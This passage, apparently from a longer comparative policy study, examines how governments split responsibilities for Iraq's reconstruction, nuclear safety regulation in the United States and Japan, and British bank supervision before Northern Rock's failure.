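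Two weeks after ORHA arrived in Baghdad, Bush announced that Paul Bremer would head a new body, the Coalition Provisional Authority, which replaced ORHA. SIGIR's *Learning From Iraq* (2013) considers this the programme's most controversial early decision. ORHA had expected to pass power quickly to an interim Iraqi government, but the new authority governed the country itself.

The new institution also changed policy. On 10 March Bush had approved Garner's plan to employ the Iraqi army on reconstruction, along with a recommendation to limit the removal of members of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath Party from public posts. Bremer's first two orders removed party members and disbanded the army, which SIGIR judged made the disorder worse. A written record of the earlier plans would not have prevented this, since the president had heard them in person and the authority Bremer led had no obligation to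 carry them out.

Like ORHA, the authority was short of people. The White House helped work out that the authority needed at least 1,200 staff, but it operated with about a third fewer than necessary. Some agencies sent staff for only three months. Congress provided $18.4 billion for reconstruction in November 2003, but contracting took so long that the authority had spent very little of it by the time it closed on 28 June 2004. The authority had paid for most of its early projects with Iraqi money.

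The next arrangement, set by a presidential order of May 2004, divided the work between departments. The State Department made reconstruction policy and the Defense Department managed the contracts. Each had its own new office in Baghdad, a military command trained the Iraqi forces, and USAID continued to run its own programmes. In 2005 the American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, decided that contracts that reimbursed companies for their costs were too wasteful. He had to ask the Defense Department to end them, and SIGIR attributes the difficulty he met to officials who answered to different masters with different agendas.

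The watchdog nearly closed during the same transition. The law required it to close by December 2004, because Congress had tied its closing date to the end of the authority Bremer led, which came earlier than expected. By October it was down to 15 staff, although most of the American money was still unspent. Congress then passed another law to keep it going. The closing date should have been tied to the spending from the start.

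### What the money bought

The government first expected to spend about $2 billion in Iraq. By 2009 Congress had appropriated about $50 billion, and the total eventually passed $60 billion. SIGIR estimated that the programme wasted at least $8 billion.

In 2009 the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR) found that the reconstruction programme had generally missed its goals for infrastructure and generally met them for the Iraqi security forces, though doubts remained about how ready those forces were. It also found a great deal of waste but relatively little fraud. Officials usually blamed the failures on poor security. SIGIR accepted that explanation but asked why the United States had attempted such a large programme in the middle of a conflict. It added that the US government lacked the organisation and resources for it.

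SIGIR also sent engineers and auditors to 170 projects and found major deficiencies in 40% of them. The rate for the whole programme was probably lower, because the inspectors chose projects partly on suspicion of fraud or waste.

The prison at Khan Bani Sa'ad, north-east of Baghdad, shows how badly a handover could go. Bremer's Coalition Provisional Authority ordered the 3,600-inmate prison in May 2004. Two years later the US government dismissed the contractor for slow progress and huge cost overruns, then hired others to finish the job. It stopped all work in June 2007, after spending almost $40 million without completing any building. Two months later the US Army Corps of Engineers unilaterally transferred the site to Iraq, although Iraqi justice ministry officials had said they did not plan to complete, occupy or guard it.

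### Attempts to build a civilian counterpart

The US government began to reorganise in July 2004, when the Secretary of State created the Office of the Coordinator for Reconstruction and Stabilization. That December, Congress authorised the office to monitor unstable countries, prepare plans across departments and train civilians to deploy. It was the closest the government had come to setting up a civilian recovery body. But it was short of money from the start, and the rest of the State Department sidelined the office to protect its own responsibilities. The office concentrated on recruiting a corps of civilian responders and played no part in Iraq, the largest reconstruction programme the United States had ever attempted.

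In November 2005 Rumsfeld also issued Directive 3000.05, which made stability operations a "core U.S. military mission" with a priority comparable to combat. A month later Bush signed a directive that gave the Secretary of State the lead in reconstruction and ordered the State and Defense Departments to integrate their plans. The Defense Department, which had the troops and money, now had to become good at recovery while the State Department was in charge of it. The directives could have worked together if the Defense Department had supplied the means and the State Department the direction. SIGIR found that the departments never integrated their plans, and that the State Department often lost the arguments that followed.

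Figures in SIGIR's two histories give an idea of how unequal the organisations were, although they cover different years and purposes.

| Organisation | Department | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORHA, March 2003 | Defense | 167 on the flight to Kuwait | $146 million in its account |
| Coalition Provisional Authority, 2003–04 | Defense | About a third fewer than it needed | Mostly Iraqi funds for early projects |
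| US forces in Iraq | Defense | More than 170,000 at their peak | Control of $45 billion of the $52 billion in the main rebuilding funds |
| Reconstruction coordinator, from 2004 | State | None in Iraq, small numbers at times in Afghanistan | Too little to succeed, in SIGIR's view |
| Its successor bureau, 2012 | State | Led by an assistant secretary | $30 million committed worldwide by September |

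Most of the 170,000 were combat troops, but many also did recovery work. Battalion commanders could pay for local projects from a special fund of $4.12 billion, and military trainers had more than $20 billion for the Iraqi army and police. The successor bureau had $30 million for Syria, Kenya, Burma and other countries, which was less than the United States had spent on the unfinished prison.

Later reforms did not close the gap. In 2008 Congress passed a law giving the coordinator more authority, but the administration never nominated anyone to the post for Senate confirmation. In 2009 the Defense Department reissued its directive to make the military's duty permanent. Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, proposed a shared fund that neither department could spend without the other's consent. Congress created one, but in January 2013 officials were still working out how to use it. By then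 the State Department had replaced the coordinator with a Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which concentrated on preventing conflicts. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID as a separate agency and eliminated the bureau when it reorganised the State Department.

Barnett had never expected much from these reforms. In his World Politics Review column, *The New Rules*, he praised *Hard Lessons* but called its closing optimism about the government's preparations "truly unwarranted". He noticed how often somebody in the book "takes charge", and concluded from the number of people who did so that none of them was actually in charge.

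### A single office for contingencies

SIGIR proposed a US Office for Contingency Operations. Every department contributed under the existing approach, and SIGIR criticised it for spreading responsibility so that nobody was fully in charge. The new office would take over the planning and management of reconstruction from State, Defense and USAID, but leave fighting to the military and diplomacy to State. It would be a recovery body much like Barnett's SysAdmin, except that it would be civilian and could not give military orders.

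Under the draft law in *Learning From Iraq*, the president would declare a "stabilization and reconstruction emergency" and set its starting date and geographical limits. The declaration would release money from a reserve fund and could give the office's director authority over other agencies' reconstruction work. A second declaration would end the emergency, and the office would then pass its remaining programmes to the host country, the State Department or USAID. Between emergencies, the office's permanent staff would write plans and run exercises with the military, preparation that ORHA had lacked.

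The draft is weaker on who would settle a dispute, because the director would report to both the Secretary of State and the Secretary of Defense. SIGIR defended this arrangement by pointing out that it had worked when SIGIR itself reported to both departments. But an auditor can publish a finding that neither secretary likes, while the head of a reconstruction programme needs them to agree on what to build, and in Iraq they often had not.

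Supporters disagreed about where the office should go. Ryan Crocker, a former ambassador to Iraq, wanted it to be independent. James Dobbins, another ambassador, preferred USAID, and Anthony Zinni, a former head of Central Command, preferred the Defense Department. SIGIR objected that any department housing it would impose its own outlook. According to POGO's *SIGIR Releases Its Final Report*, members of Congress introduced a bill in June 2013, but Congress never created the office.

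SIGIR's record better supports its other proposal, a permanent inspector general who could follow money across departments, though SIGIR had an interest in recommending a body like itself. POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, calculated that SIGIR returned about $8 for every dollar it cost. That figure includes savings that agencies might have made if they had followed SIGIR's advice. The return was about $3.40 if only direct savings and money recovered through the courts are counted.

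### Would two forces have done better?

Fighting and rebuilding overlapped in Iraq for years, and at least 719 people died while working on reconstruction. This overlap is the most serious difficulty for Barnett's plan. In the first week of April 2003, General John Abizaid, the deputy head of Central Command, told Garner to expect a guerrilla war. By the spring of 2007, the country was close to civil war. If Leviathan had needed to wait until the fighting was safely over, it could not have handed over at any point in those four years.

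The programme's best period also came when the two jobs were combined. In 2007 General David Petraeus and Ambassador Crocker adopted a joint plan, placed civilian teams inside combat brigades, and paid about 100,000 people, mostly Sunni insurgents, to stop fighting. Violence fell sharply. SIGIR credits the two men with integrating their work in a way their institutions had not managed. But the plan also brought more than 25,000 extra troops, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from working together. The integration also depended on two people who happened to cooperate well.

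Barnett's design partly answers the objection about overlap. SysAdmin would include Marines and fight insurgents, so it could take over once the enemy's main forces were beaten, without waiting for peace. The more it fought, though, the more it would resemble a second army that needed its own intelligence and air support. Barnett (2007), in *How our military evolves in this long war*, also pointed to a new counter-insurgency manual from the Army and Marines as evidence that the existing forces were developing SysAdmin's abilities in Iraq and Afghanistan. The case for creating two forces was weaker if one could learn both jobs, even slowly.

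Critics also fear that the richer organisation will ignore the poorer one, as happened to ORHA and the State Department's coordinator. But ORHA was a late and badly equipped office within the Defense Department, and the coordinator never worked in Iraq, so neither was a fair test of a strong, separate recovery body. Their experience does cast doubt on the idea that a new mandate will produce cooperation by itself. Barnett wanted a force too large for the generals to overlook, and the United States never built one.

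The last worry is that a military free of responsibility for the aftermath would start wars too readily. A reviewer of *Blueprint for Action*, Barnett's 2005 sequel, thought his first book had allowed the United States to use Leviathan whenever it wanted. According to the reviewer, the sequel puts SysAdmin first and limits Leviathan to making SysAdmin's work possible. This was the closest Barnett came to answering the worry, and it would work only if SysAdmin had a say before the war began.

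Iraq is not evidence that lacking a recovery force makes leaders cautious. Most policymakers saw reconstruction as a minor issue, according to SIGIR, and Bush was calling war inevitable a month before he created ORHA. In February 2003 Garner held a two-day rehearsal with every agency involved, where participants listed the "showstoppers", the problems that could wreck the whole effort. They ranked security first, because there were too few troops to secure the main cities, and the lack of money for reconstruction second. Garner took some of these concerns to the president on 10 March, ten days before the invasion began, but he had no power to delay anything.

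## Nuclear power in the United States and Japan

Nuclear power is the best-known test of separating the job of promoting a technology from the job of regulating its safety. The United States separated the two by a 1974 law, less than five years before its worst commercial reactor accident, at Three Mile Island. Japan did so in 2012, the year after its worst, at Fukushima.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology and much harder to detect than a nuclear weapon. Hatz replies that people can still learn from the nuclear arrangements that failed, even where nobody would copy the ones that worked.

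### One commission with three jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the government's near-monopoly on atomic technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and required the AEC to keep making weapons, encourage a civilian nuclear industry, and protect the public from that industry's hazards.

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the 1954 law mostly to the Cold War. The country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. Some members of Congress thought even the AEC was too slow, and a bill to make it build six pilot plants narrowly failed in 1956. In the multitask model, this means the reward for promotion was high from the start. One commissioner, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great hazard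 was that "unnecessary regulation" would end the technology before it could develop.

The AEC set up a serious regulatory system. A company needed one permit to build a reactor and a second to run it. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each application separately from the AEC's staff. But the commissioners who made the final decision were also trying to get reactors built. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie. The AEC granted the construction permit despite the advisory committee's reservations.

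### What the critics documented

The most damaging episode concerned emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. Until the mid-1960s the AEC assumed that the containment building would hold even if the core melted. The advisory committee pressed it to check this assumption. In 1967 a task force reported that a melting core could breach the building if emergency cooling failed, which meant that public safety depended heavily on a cooling system that nobody had tested properly.

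The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho, but the project was repeatedly delayed, partly because the AEC moved money from safety research to the fast breeder, a reactor that would produce more fuel than it used. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran preliminary tests on a simulated core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, whose core was 144 inches long, so the tests did not prove that the real systems would fail, but they called into question the methods engineers used to predict what would happen.

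The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It then published interim safety criteria in June 1971, before its task force had finished its study. According to Walker and Wellock, it wanted to avoid licensing delays and protect support for the breeder reactor. The public hearings that followed lasted 135 days, and the AEC made only small but important changes to the criteria. The diverted money and the withheld results are strong evidence of a conflict of interest.

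Other charges were weaker. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, estimated that the agency's radiation limits would allow 17,000 extra cancers a year, and they later raised the figure to 32,000. They assumed that everyone in the country received the maximum dose, although in 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the permitted radioactivity. Most specialists sided with the AEC, but in 1971 it proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) describes this as a retreat. Walker and Wellock see it as partly an extra precaution and partly an attempt to undercut the critics.

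Critics also blamed the AEC for ignoring the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers and lakes. The AEC said the law limited its authority to radiation, and the courts agreed. But the AEC opposed bills to widen its powers unless Congress applied the same rules to coal and oil plants, because it feared nuclear power would lose business. A regulator with no stake in the industry would have had less reason to worry about lost business.

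The AEC began to change before Congress broke it up. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, declined to appeal a court ruling that the AEC had neglected environmental law. That October he told industry leaders not to expect the AEC to fight their political and commercial battles. His speech pleased many environmentalists, but the disputes continued, so changing the AEC's leader without changing its mandate had only limited success.

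Walker and Wellock also argue that the public disputes hid how much the AEC's regulatory staff had demanded of companies despite the companies' objections. Both men were historians at the agency that inherited this staff, so they may have been inclined to defend the staff, though their account of the cooling tests is hardly flattering.

### The split of 1974

By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it, though for different reasons, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. Critics wanted a stricter regulator. President Richard Nixon, facing an oil embargo, asked Congress for an agency that could focus on licensing plants and presumably license them faster.

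In its report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations described the AEC's regulatory division as "weak and undernourished". The committee compared the division's budget with the combined budget for regulation and civilian reactor development. The last column below shows the regulatory budget divided by the number of plants.

| Fiscal year | Development and regulation | Regulation alone | Share | Plants, including those planned | Regulation per plant |
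|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | $239 million | $9 million | 3.8% | 104 | $87,000 |
| 1972 | $287 million | $27 million | 9.4% | 177 | $153,000 |
| 1974 | $386 million | $54 million | 14.0% | 247 | $219,000 |

In 1974 the AEC still spent less on regulation than on development, but the regulatory budget had grown sixfold in five years, faster than the industry. Public criticism had evidently pushed money towards safety while one agency still handled both tasks. But the regulatory division still depended on outside contractors for its safety research, which they did mostly in laboratories that belonged to the development side. The division's only laboratory was worth $1.7 million, while the AEC as a whole had technical facilities worth $9.7 billion.

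The administration's original bill would have renamed the AEC and left its regulatory division intact. It would also have left the regulator to rely on the new research agency or on contractors for safety studies. The committee wanted the regulator to have its own research staff and guaranteed access to the research agency's information and laboratories, because it thought the separation would otherwise be incomplete.

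President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. It replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over research, development and the weapons programme. Both opened on 19 January 1975. The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC's commissioners now made the final decisions on safety and no longer had to divide their time between regulation and development.

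### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The emergency system started correctly, but the operators misread their instruments and cut its flow almost to nothing, and about half the core melted. The containment building held and very little radioactivity escaped, but about 144,000 people left the area over five days.

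President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The commission's overview of the regulator, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reported that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the agency. The NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety and was reluctant to apply new standards to old plants. One serving NRC commissioner said he still thought the agency was basically geared to nurturing a growing industry.

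The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that when a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC called it "generic" and could license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the advisory committee asked for further study of possible accidents before Unit 2 began commercial operation. NRC staff classed the request as generic, and the NRC licensed the plant two years later with the matter unresolved. As early as 1975, the NRC had also considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents, but industry opposition delayed them.

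Other failures had little to do with promotion. The valve that stuck open did not count as "safety-related" because a second valve behind it could stop a leak, and the second valve was excluded because the first was in front of it. Inspectors therefore ordinarily had no reason to look at either.

The NRC had also mishandled the transfer of Unit 2 between two of its divisions, despite having been created as a separate regulator. One division handled plants until they had a licence, and the other supervised them once they were running. The second could refuse to take over a plant that still had many open safety questions. At the time of the accident, 13 months after Unit 2 received its licence, neither division was giving it enough attention.

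The NRC had a warning of almost the same accident. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted emergency cooling after a similar valve failure. An NRC publication listed the incident as a valve malfunction and did not mention what the operators had done. An inspector tried for about five months in 1978 to get his superiors to act, then went directly to two commissioners. They took him seriously, but they met him only a week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

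The Kemeny commission also strongly criticized the emergency response. The NRC's commissioners, their staff in Maryland, the field offices and the people at the plant failed to keep one another informed. For several days experts disagreed about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. Walker and Wellock credit Harold Denton, the NRC's chief official at the site, with calming residents by explaining that the danger was not immediate.

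Kemeny's commission doubted that five equal commissioners could manage the agency or an emergency, and recommended replacing them with a single administrator from outside the NRC. The government kept the five commissioners, but a reorganisation plan in 1980 gave the chairman sole authority during emergencies. The NRC also stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site, tightened operator training, and set up an office to look for patterns in incident reports.

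Four years may have been too short for the split to work. The NRC had inherited the AEC's staff, and Kemeny's commission found the old attitudes especially among senior officials below the top level. The commissioners no longer had a duty to promote nuclear power, but their staff kept habits learned under that duty. Many of the changes that the AEC's critics had wanted came only in response to an accident.

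### The charge of too much caution

Critics later made the opposite complaint, that an agency whose only aim is safety may demand precautions that cost more than they are worth, because people blame a regulator for an accident but hardly anyone blames it for a safe plant that a company never builds. Those precautions may push the country towards coal or gas, which have dangers of their own.

President Donald Trump adopted this argument in an executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors that the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. In the order, Trump accuses the NRC of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard to the drawbacks.

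These figures show how little the country built, but not why. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reported that the industry had struggled to compete with cheap natural gas and had closed a dozen reactors in recent years. It also quoted the head of Constellation, the largest American operator of nuclear plants, who called regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem. He had an interest in saying so, but he also knew what licensing cost. The order is more persuasive as an argument that delay does harm than as proof that the NRC caused the decline.

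The order leaves the 1974 split in place but requires the NRC's mission to include "facilitating nuclear power" while ensuring safety. Congress had already moved in this direction with a 2024 law directing the NRC not to limit the use of nuclear energy unnecessarily. The order goes much further into how the agency works, requiring it to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, cut staff, reduce the advisory committee's role, and rewrite all its regulations, also within 18 months. It also directs the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk.

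By November 2026 the NRC had carried out a good part of this programme:

- In March it approved an optional set of rules for licensing reactors. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, noticed that the final version dropped a proposed requirement to keep the public's exposure to radioactive releases "as low as is reasonably achievable". The NRC replied that its general radiation standards were sufficient.
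- In the autumn it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse data from reactors tested by the energy and defence departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported the NRC's assurance that it would still review every application independently.
- On 3 November it published shorter procedures for hearings in which opponents contest a licence, with strict deadlines. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) called these the most significant changes to its procedures since 2004. The NRC had dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who are not lawyers.
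- On 17 November it published a rule that narrows the advisory committee's work, due to take effect in February 2027 unless it receives significant objections.

The last change narrows the ACRS's role as a second check on reactor safety. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee will no longer review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, and it will lose the right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The NRC estimates that this will save about $390,000 a year. The committee's chairman supports the change, and the NRC can still ask it for particular studies. But the committee questioned the containment building in the 1960s and asked for more work on Three Mile Island in 1976, both times before anyone else in the system wanted to deal with the problem.

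Reusing test data from other departments may avoid a lot of duplicated work. But it also brings back some of the dependence that the Senate committee tried to end in 1974, because the Energy Department promotes the reactors it tests. An error in its data could mislead both the department and the NRC. Under another order that Trump signed the same day, the energy and defence departments can authorise some reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC.

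Nobody can yet tell whether the reforms have made reactors less safe, because serious accidents are rare and most of the new rules have barely been used. But the agency has already lost staff. FedScoop reported unusually high attrition and a White House proposal to cut nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people. Setting faster deadlines with fewer experts is risky, even if the old rules needed changing.

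### Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, created in 2001, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between promotion and safety jobs during their careers. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission advised the government and checked the agency's work but had few powers of its own.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off almost all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down over the next few days. The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former head of the Science Council of Japan. The commission interviewed more than 1,000 people and reported in July 2012.

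Kurokawa's commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The safety agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could black out the plant. The agency did not make TEPCO fix this, and the public did not know. This was a more serious failure than anything the Kemeny commission found, and it fits the prediction that an agency with conflicting aims will neglect the aim that outsiders cannot see.

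The emergency plan clearly required TEPCO to report the loss of emergency cooling. The prime minister then had to declare a nuclear emergency, which would activate the response bodies. TEPCO reported the loss at about 4.45 that afternoon, and Prime Minister Naoto Kan declared the emergency at 7.03, after breaking off to meet other party leaders. The two-hour delay probably affected residents, who had to wait for instructions, more than it affected the reactors.

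Under the plan, officials from every level of government would together direct the local response from an off-site centre about five kilometres from the plant. The earthquake damaged the centre's power and communications, and many of the officials could not reach it. The building had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, although a government audit had recommended them two years earlier. On 15 March the staff abandoned the centre and moved to the city of Fukushima.

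The prime minister's office took over much of the centre's work. Kan expected technical advice from the safety agency, but its director was an economist by training and could not answer his questions. TEPCO's liaison in the office had little information from the plant. On the morning of 12 March, Kan flew to the plant to find out why the company was taking so long to release pressure from a reactor. The Diet's commission thought his visit took up the plant managers' time and confused the chain of command. When a reactor building exploded later that day, Kan's staff saw it on television before TEPCO explained what had happened.

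That evening the plant began pumping seawater into a reactor to cool it. TEPCO's liaison called from the prime minister's office and told the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop, because Kan had not yet approved it. TEPCO's headquarters agreed. Cooling continued only because Yoshida, who had less authority but the best information, disobeyed. He announced the order over the video link but quietly told his staff to keep pumping.

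Early on 15 March, Kan came to believe that TEPCO was about to abandon the plant. He went to its headquarters, told its managers that they could not leave, and set up a joint command centre there. Information then reached the government much faster, but the centre was set up four days after the accident began. Investigators disagree about how much credit Kan deserves. The Diet's commission concluded that TEPCO had never planned a complete withdrawal, while investigators in a private inquiry thought that his intervention may have been decisive.

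Residents suffered most from the confusion. The government ordered people within three kilometres of the plant to leave on the first evening, then extended the zone to 10 and 20 kilometres within a day. Only about a fifth of the people in the neighbouring towns knew of the accident when the first order came. Some residents moved several times, and at least 60 hospital and care-home patients died during or soon after the evacuation. The safety agency could not coordinate hospitals, and the local authorities that knew the patients lacked information about how the accident was developing.

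### Japan's new institutions

After the accident, Japan divided the work among a new regulator, a recovery body and a fund. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened in September 2012 and replaced both the safety agency and the Nuclear Safety Commission. It has five commissioners and sits under the Ministry of the Environment, which does not promote nuclear power. The law generally forbids the Authority's officials to return to departments that do. Because of the confusion over seawater, the law also bars the prime minister from overruling the Authority's technical judgements about a reactor during an emergency.

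The Authority has been much stricter than its predecessor, although most of its first staff came from the bodies it replaced. It introduced new standards in 2013 and applied them to existing plants, which the NRC had been reluctant to do before Three Mile Island. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and companies had restarted only 14 by the end of 2024. In November 2024 the Authority refused permission for a reactor at Tsuruga, its first refusal under the new standards, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. It also barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant for more than two years because of poor security.

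In 2023 the Diet took back some of the Authority's power by moving the limit on reactors' working lives from the law that the Authority enforces to one that the economy ministry administers. Reactors can now run beyond 60 years if they have spent time shut down. One of the Authority's five commissioners voted against the change. The Authority still inspects old reactors.

The Reconstruction Agency, which is under the prime minister, opened in February 2012 to coordinate rebuilding after the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident of eleven months earlier. The government planned to spend about ¥32 trillion on rebuilding in the first ten years. Towns on the coast have new housing, roads and sea walls, and the number of evacuees from Fukushima prefecture fell from about 165,000 in 2012 to about 25,000 in 2025. The decline includes people who settled elsewhere and no longer count as evacuees.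 Futaba, one of the two towns beside the plant, had about 7,000 residents before the accident and fewer than 200 in early 2025. The Diet originally planned to close the agency in 2021 but extended it to 2031.

A state-backed fund, created in 2011, lends TEPCO the money to compensate its victims. In 2014 the government added decommissioning to the fund's duties. TEPCO had paid out about ¥11 trillion by 2024, so the fund has achieved its most urgent purpose, keeping the company from collapsing before it could compensate people. Decommissioning has gone badly. The reactors contain about 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris, and TEPCO recovered its first sample, less than a gram, in November 2024. In 2025 an expert panel expected large-scale removal to begin in 2037 at the earliest.

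The fund also has a conflicting mandate. The state became TEPCO's majority owner through it in 2012, and TEPCO must repay compensation costs largely from its profits. Those profits depend heavily on restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. So although Japan separated safety regulation from promotion, the fund that pays for recovery has a financial interest in running more reactors.

Japan still had no permanent body to manage disasters of every kind from preparation to recovery. After a large earthquake in Noto in 2024, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba promised to create one. His successor's cabinet approved a plan in December 2025 to open a disaster management agency during 2026. Under the plan, the agency could make formal recommendations to other ministries but not give them orders, so a serious dispute would still go to the prime minister.

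### What separation changed

Separation worked best where it gave a regulator the power to refuse. The AEC's commissioners could set aside a safety warning for the sake of the breeder programme, but the NRC's commissioners had no such programme. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has kept reactors shut at great cost to their owners. It changed more quickly than the American regulator, although both inherited staff from their predecessors. This is most likely because Japan reformed after a catastrophe, when the public was unlikely to accept a lenient regulator, while Congress acted during an energy crisis and partly to speed up licensing.

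Having a separate regulator did little to solve information problems in either country. The NRC had the warning from Davis-Besse and failed to use it, and both regulators depend on companies for most of what they know about a plant. Separation also did not protect the regulators from elected politicians, who weakened both without merging them back with the agencies that promote nuclear power. The American changes go further because they affect the regulator's mission and staffing.

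The United States and Japan differ in who decides whether a reactor can restart. In the United States, the decision clearly belongs to the NRC, which kept the undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island shut for more than six years after the accident at Unit 2 before allowing it to restart. In Japan, the Authority decides only whether a reactor meets its standards, and the national government in practice waits for the local governor to agree, although no law requires this. Two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa passed the Authority's safety review in 2017, but the first of them did not restart until January 2026.

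## The failure of Northern Rock and the British reforms that followed

In 1997 Britain's new Labour government divided bank oversight among three authorities. Until then the Bank of England, the country's central bank, had both supervised banks and lent to them in emergencies, with mixed results. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International closed in 1991 with substantial losses for its depositors, and one trader's losses brought down Barings in 1995, but neither failure caused a run. In 2007, under the divided system, Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in Newcastle, suffered Britain's first bank run since Victorian times.

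### Three authorities and a memorandum

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over supervising individual banks from the Bank of England on 1 June 1998 (Bank of England, 1998). The Bank remained responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole. It could also act as lender of last resort, lending to a sound bank that had run short of cash and could not borrow elsewhere. The National Audit Office's *The Nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) explains that in a crisis the Treasury had to authorise any rescue and any use of public funds.

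None of the three had special powers to resolve a failing bank, which means taking control of it and keeping its essential services running while its owners and some of its investors bear the losses.

The arrangement rested on a memorandum first written in 1997. The 2006 version, the *Memorandum of Understanding* between HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), made avoiding duplication one of its four principles, which Landau would have objected to. The FSA and the Bank had to alert the Treasury to serious problems, but they decided when it needed to know. A Standing Committee of deputies, chaired by the Treasury, met every month. In exceptional circumstances the heads of the three bodies would meet instead, with the Chancellor of the Exchequer representing the Treasury. The Bank's Governor and the FSA's chairman would each give the Chancellor their own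 assessment.

The memorandum clearly gave the Chancellor the final say over a rescue. It was vaguer about who would prepare the options and make sure the others were ready. It referred to arrangements for choosing a lead authority for each problem, and left the form of the response to be "determined at the time". The committee was therefore closer to a coordinating council than a lead agency, although one of its members controlled the money. The Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding for Financial Stability* (2006) called the framework "robust and effective" before a bank run had tested it.

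In 2004, before Northern Rock failed, the authorities rehearsed a national bank crisis and found gaps in the protection of depositors. The Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons found that the Treasury did not make fixing them a priority (reported in Bdaily, 2009). The Treasury was responsible for the law and the FSA wrote the compensation rules, so either could have pressed for a change.

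### What the supervisor knew

Northern Rock was a building society, a mortgage lender owned by its savers and borrowers, until it became a bank in October 1997. According to *Shattered on the Rock?* (Milne and Wood, 2008), its assets then grew from £15.8 billion to £101 billion by the end of 2006, while the share of its funding that came from ordinary savers and other retail customers fell from 62.7% to 22.4%. Most of the rest came from investors who bought securities backed by its mortgages or made it loans, many for less than a year. The rules for building societies would have forbidden this mix of funding.

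In June 2007 the FSA allowed Northern Rock to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed, under international rules known as Basel II. The risk weight on its home loans dropped from 50% to 15%. With the standard requirement of 8%, the capital it had to hold against £100 of mortgages fell from £4 to £1.20. On 25 July, two weeks before its funding dried up, the bank raised its interim dividend by 30.3%.

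That same month the FSA told Northern Rock that its stress tests were inadequate. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, later said the regulator had asked for more tests of what would happen if cash ran short. Adam Applegarth, who ran Northern Rock, thought the request was mainly about losses on loans, such as from a 40% fall in house prices.

The FSA's liquidity rules were also inadequate. They required a bank to hold enough liquid assets to survive the first week of a crisis, which was supposed to give the authorities time to arrange an orderly resolution. But no law provided for such a resolution, and the crisis lasted much longer than a week.

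The three-way split does not explain these mistakes, because they happened inside a single institution that had most of the relevant facts. But the split did make it harder for anyone to see the whole danger. The Bank's governing body later commissioned Plenderleith to review its 2008 emergency lending. His *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (2012) found an "underlap" between the authorities. The Bank depended on the FSA for data about individual banks, and those data were backward-looking and lacked detail, while the FSA paid less attention to the state of the whole system.

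### From the market freeze to the guarantee

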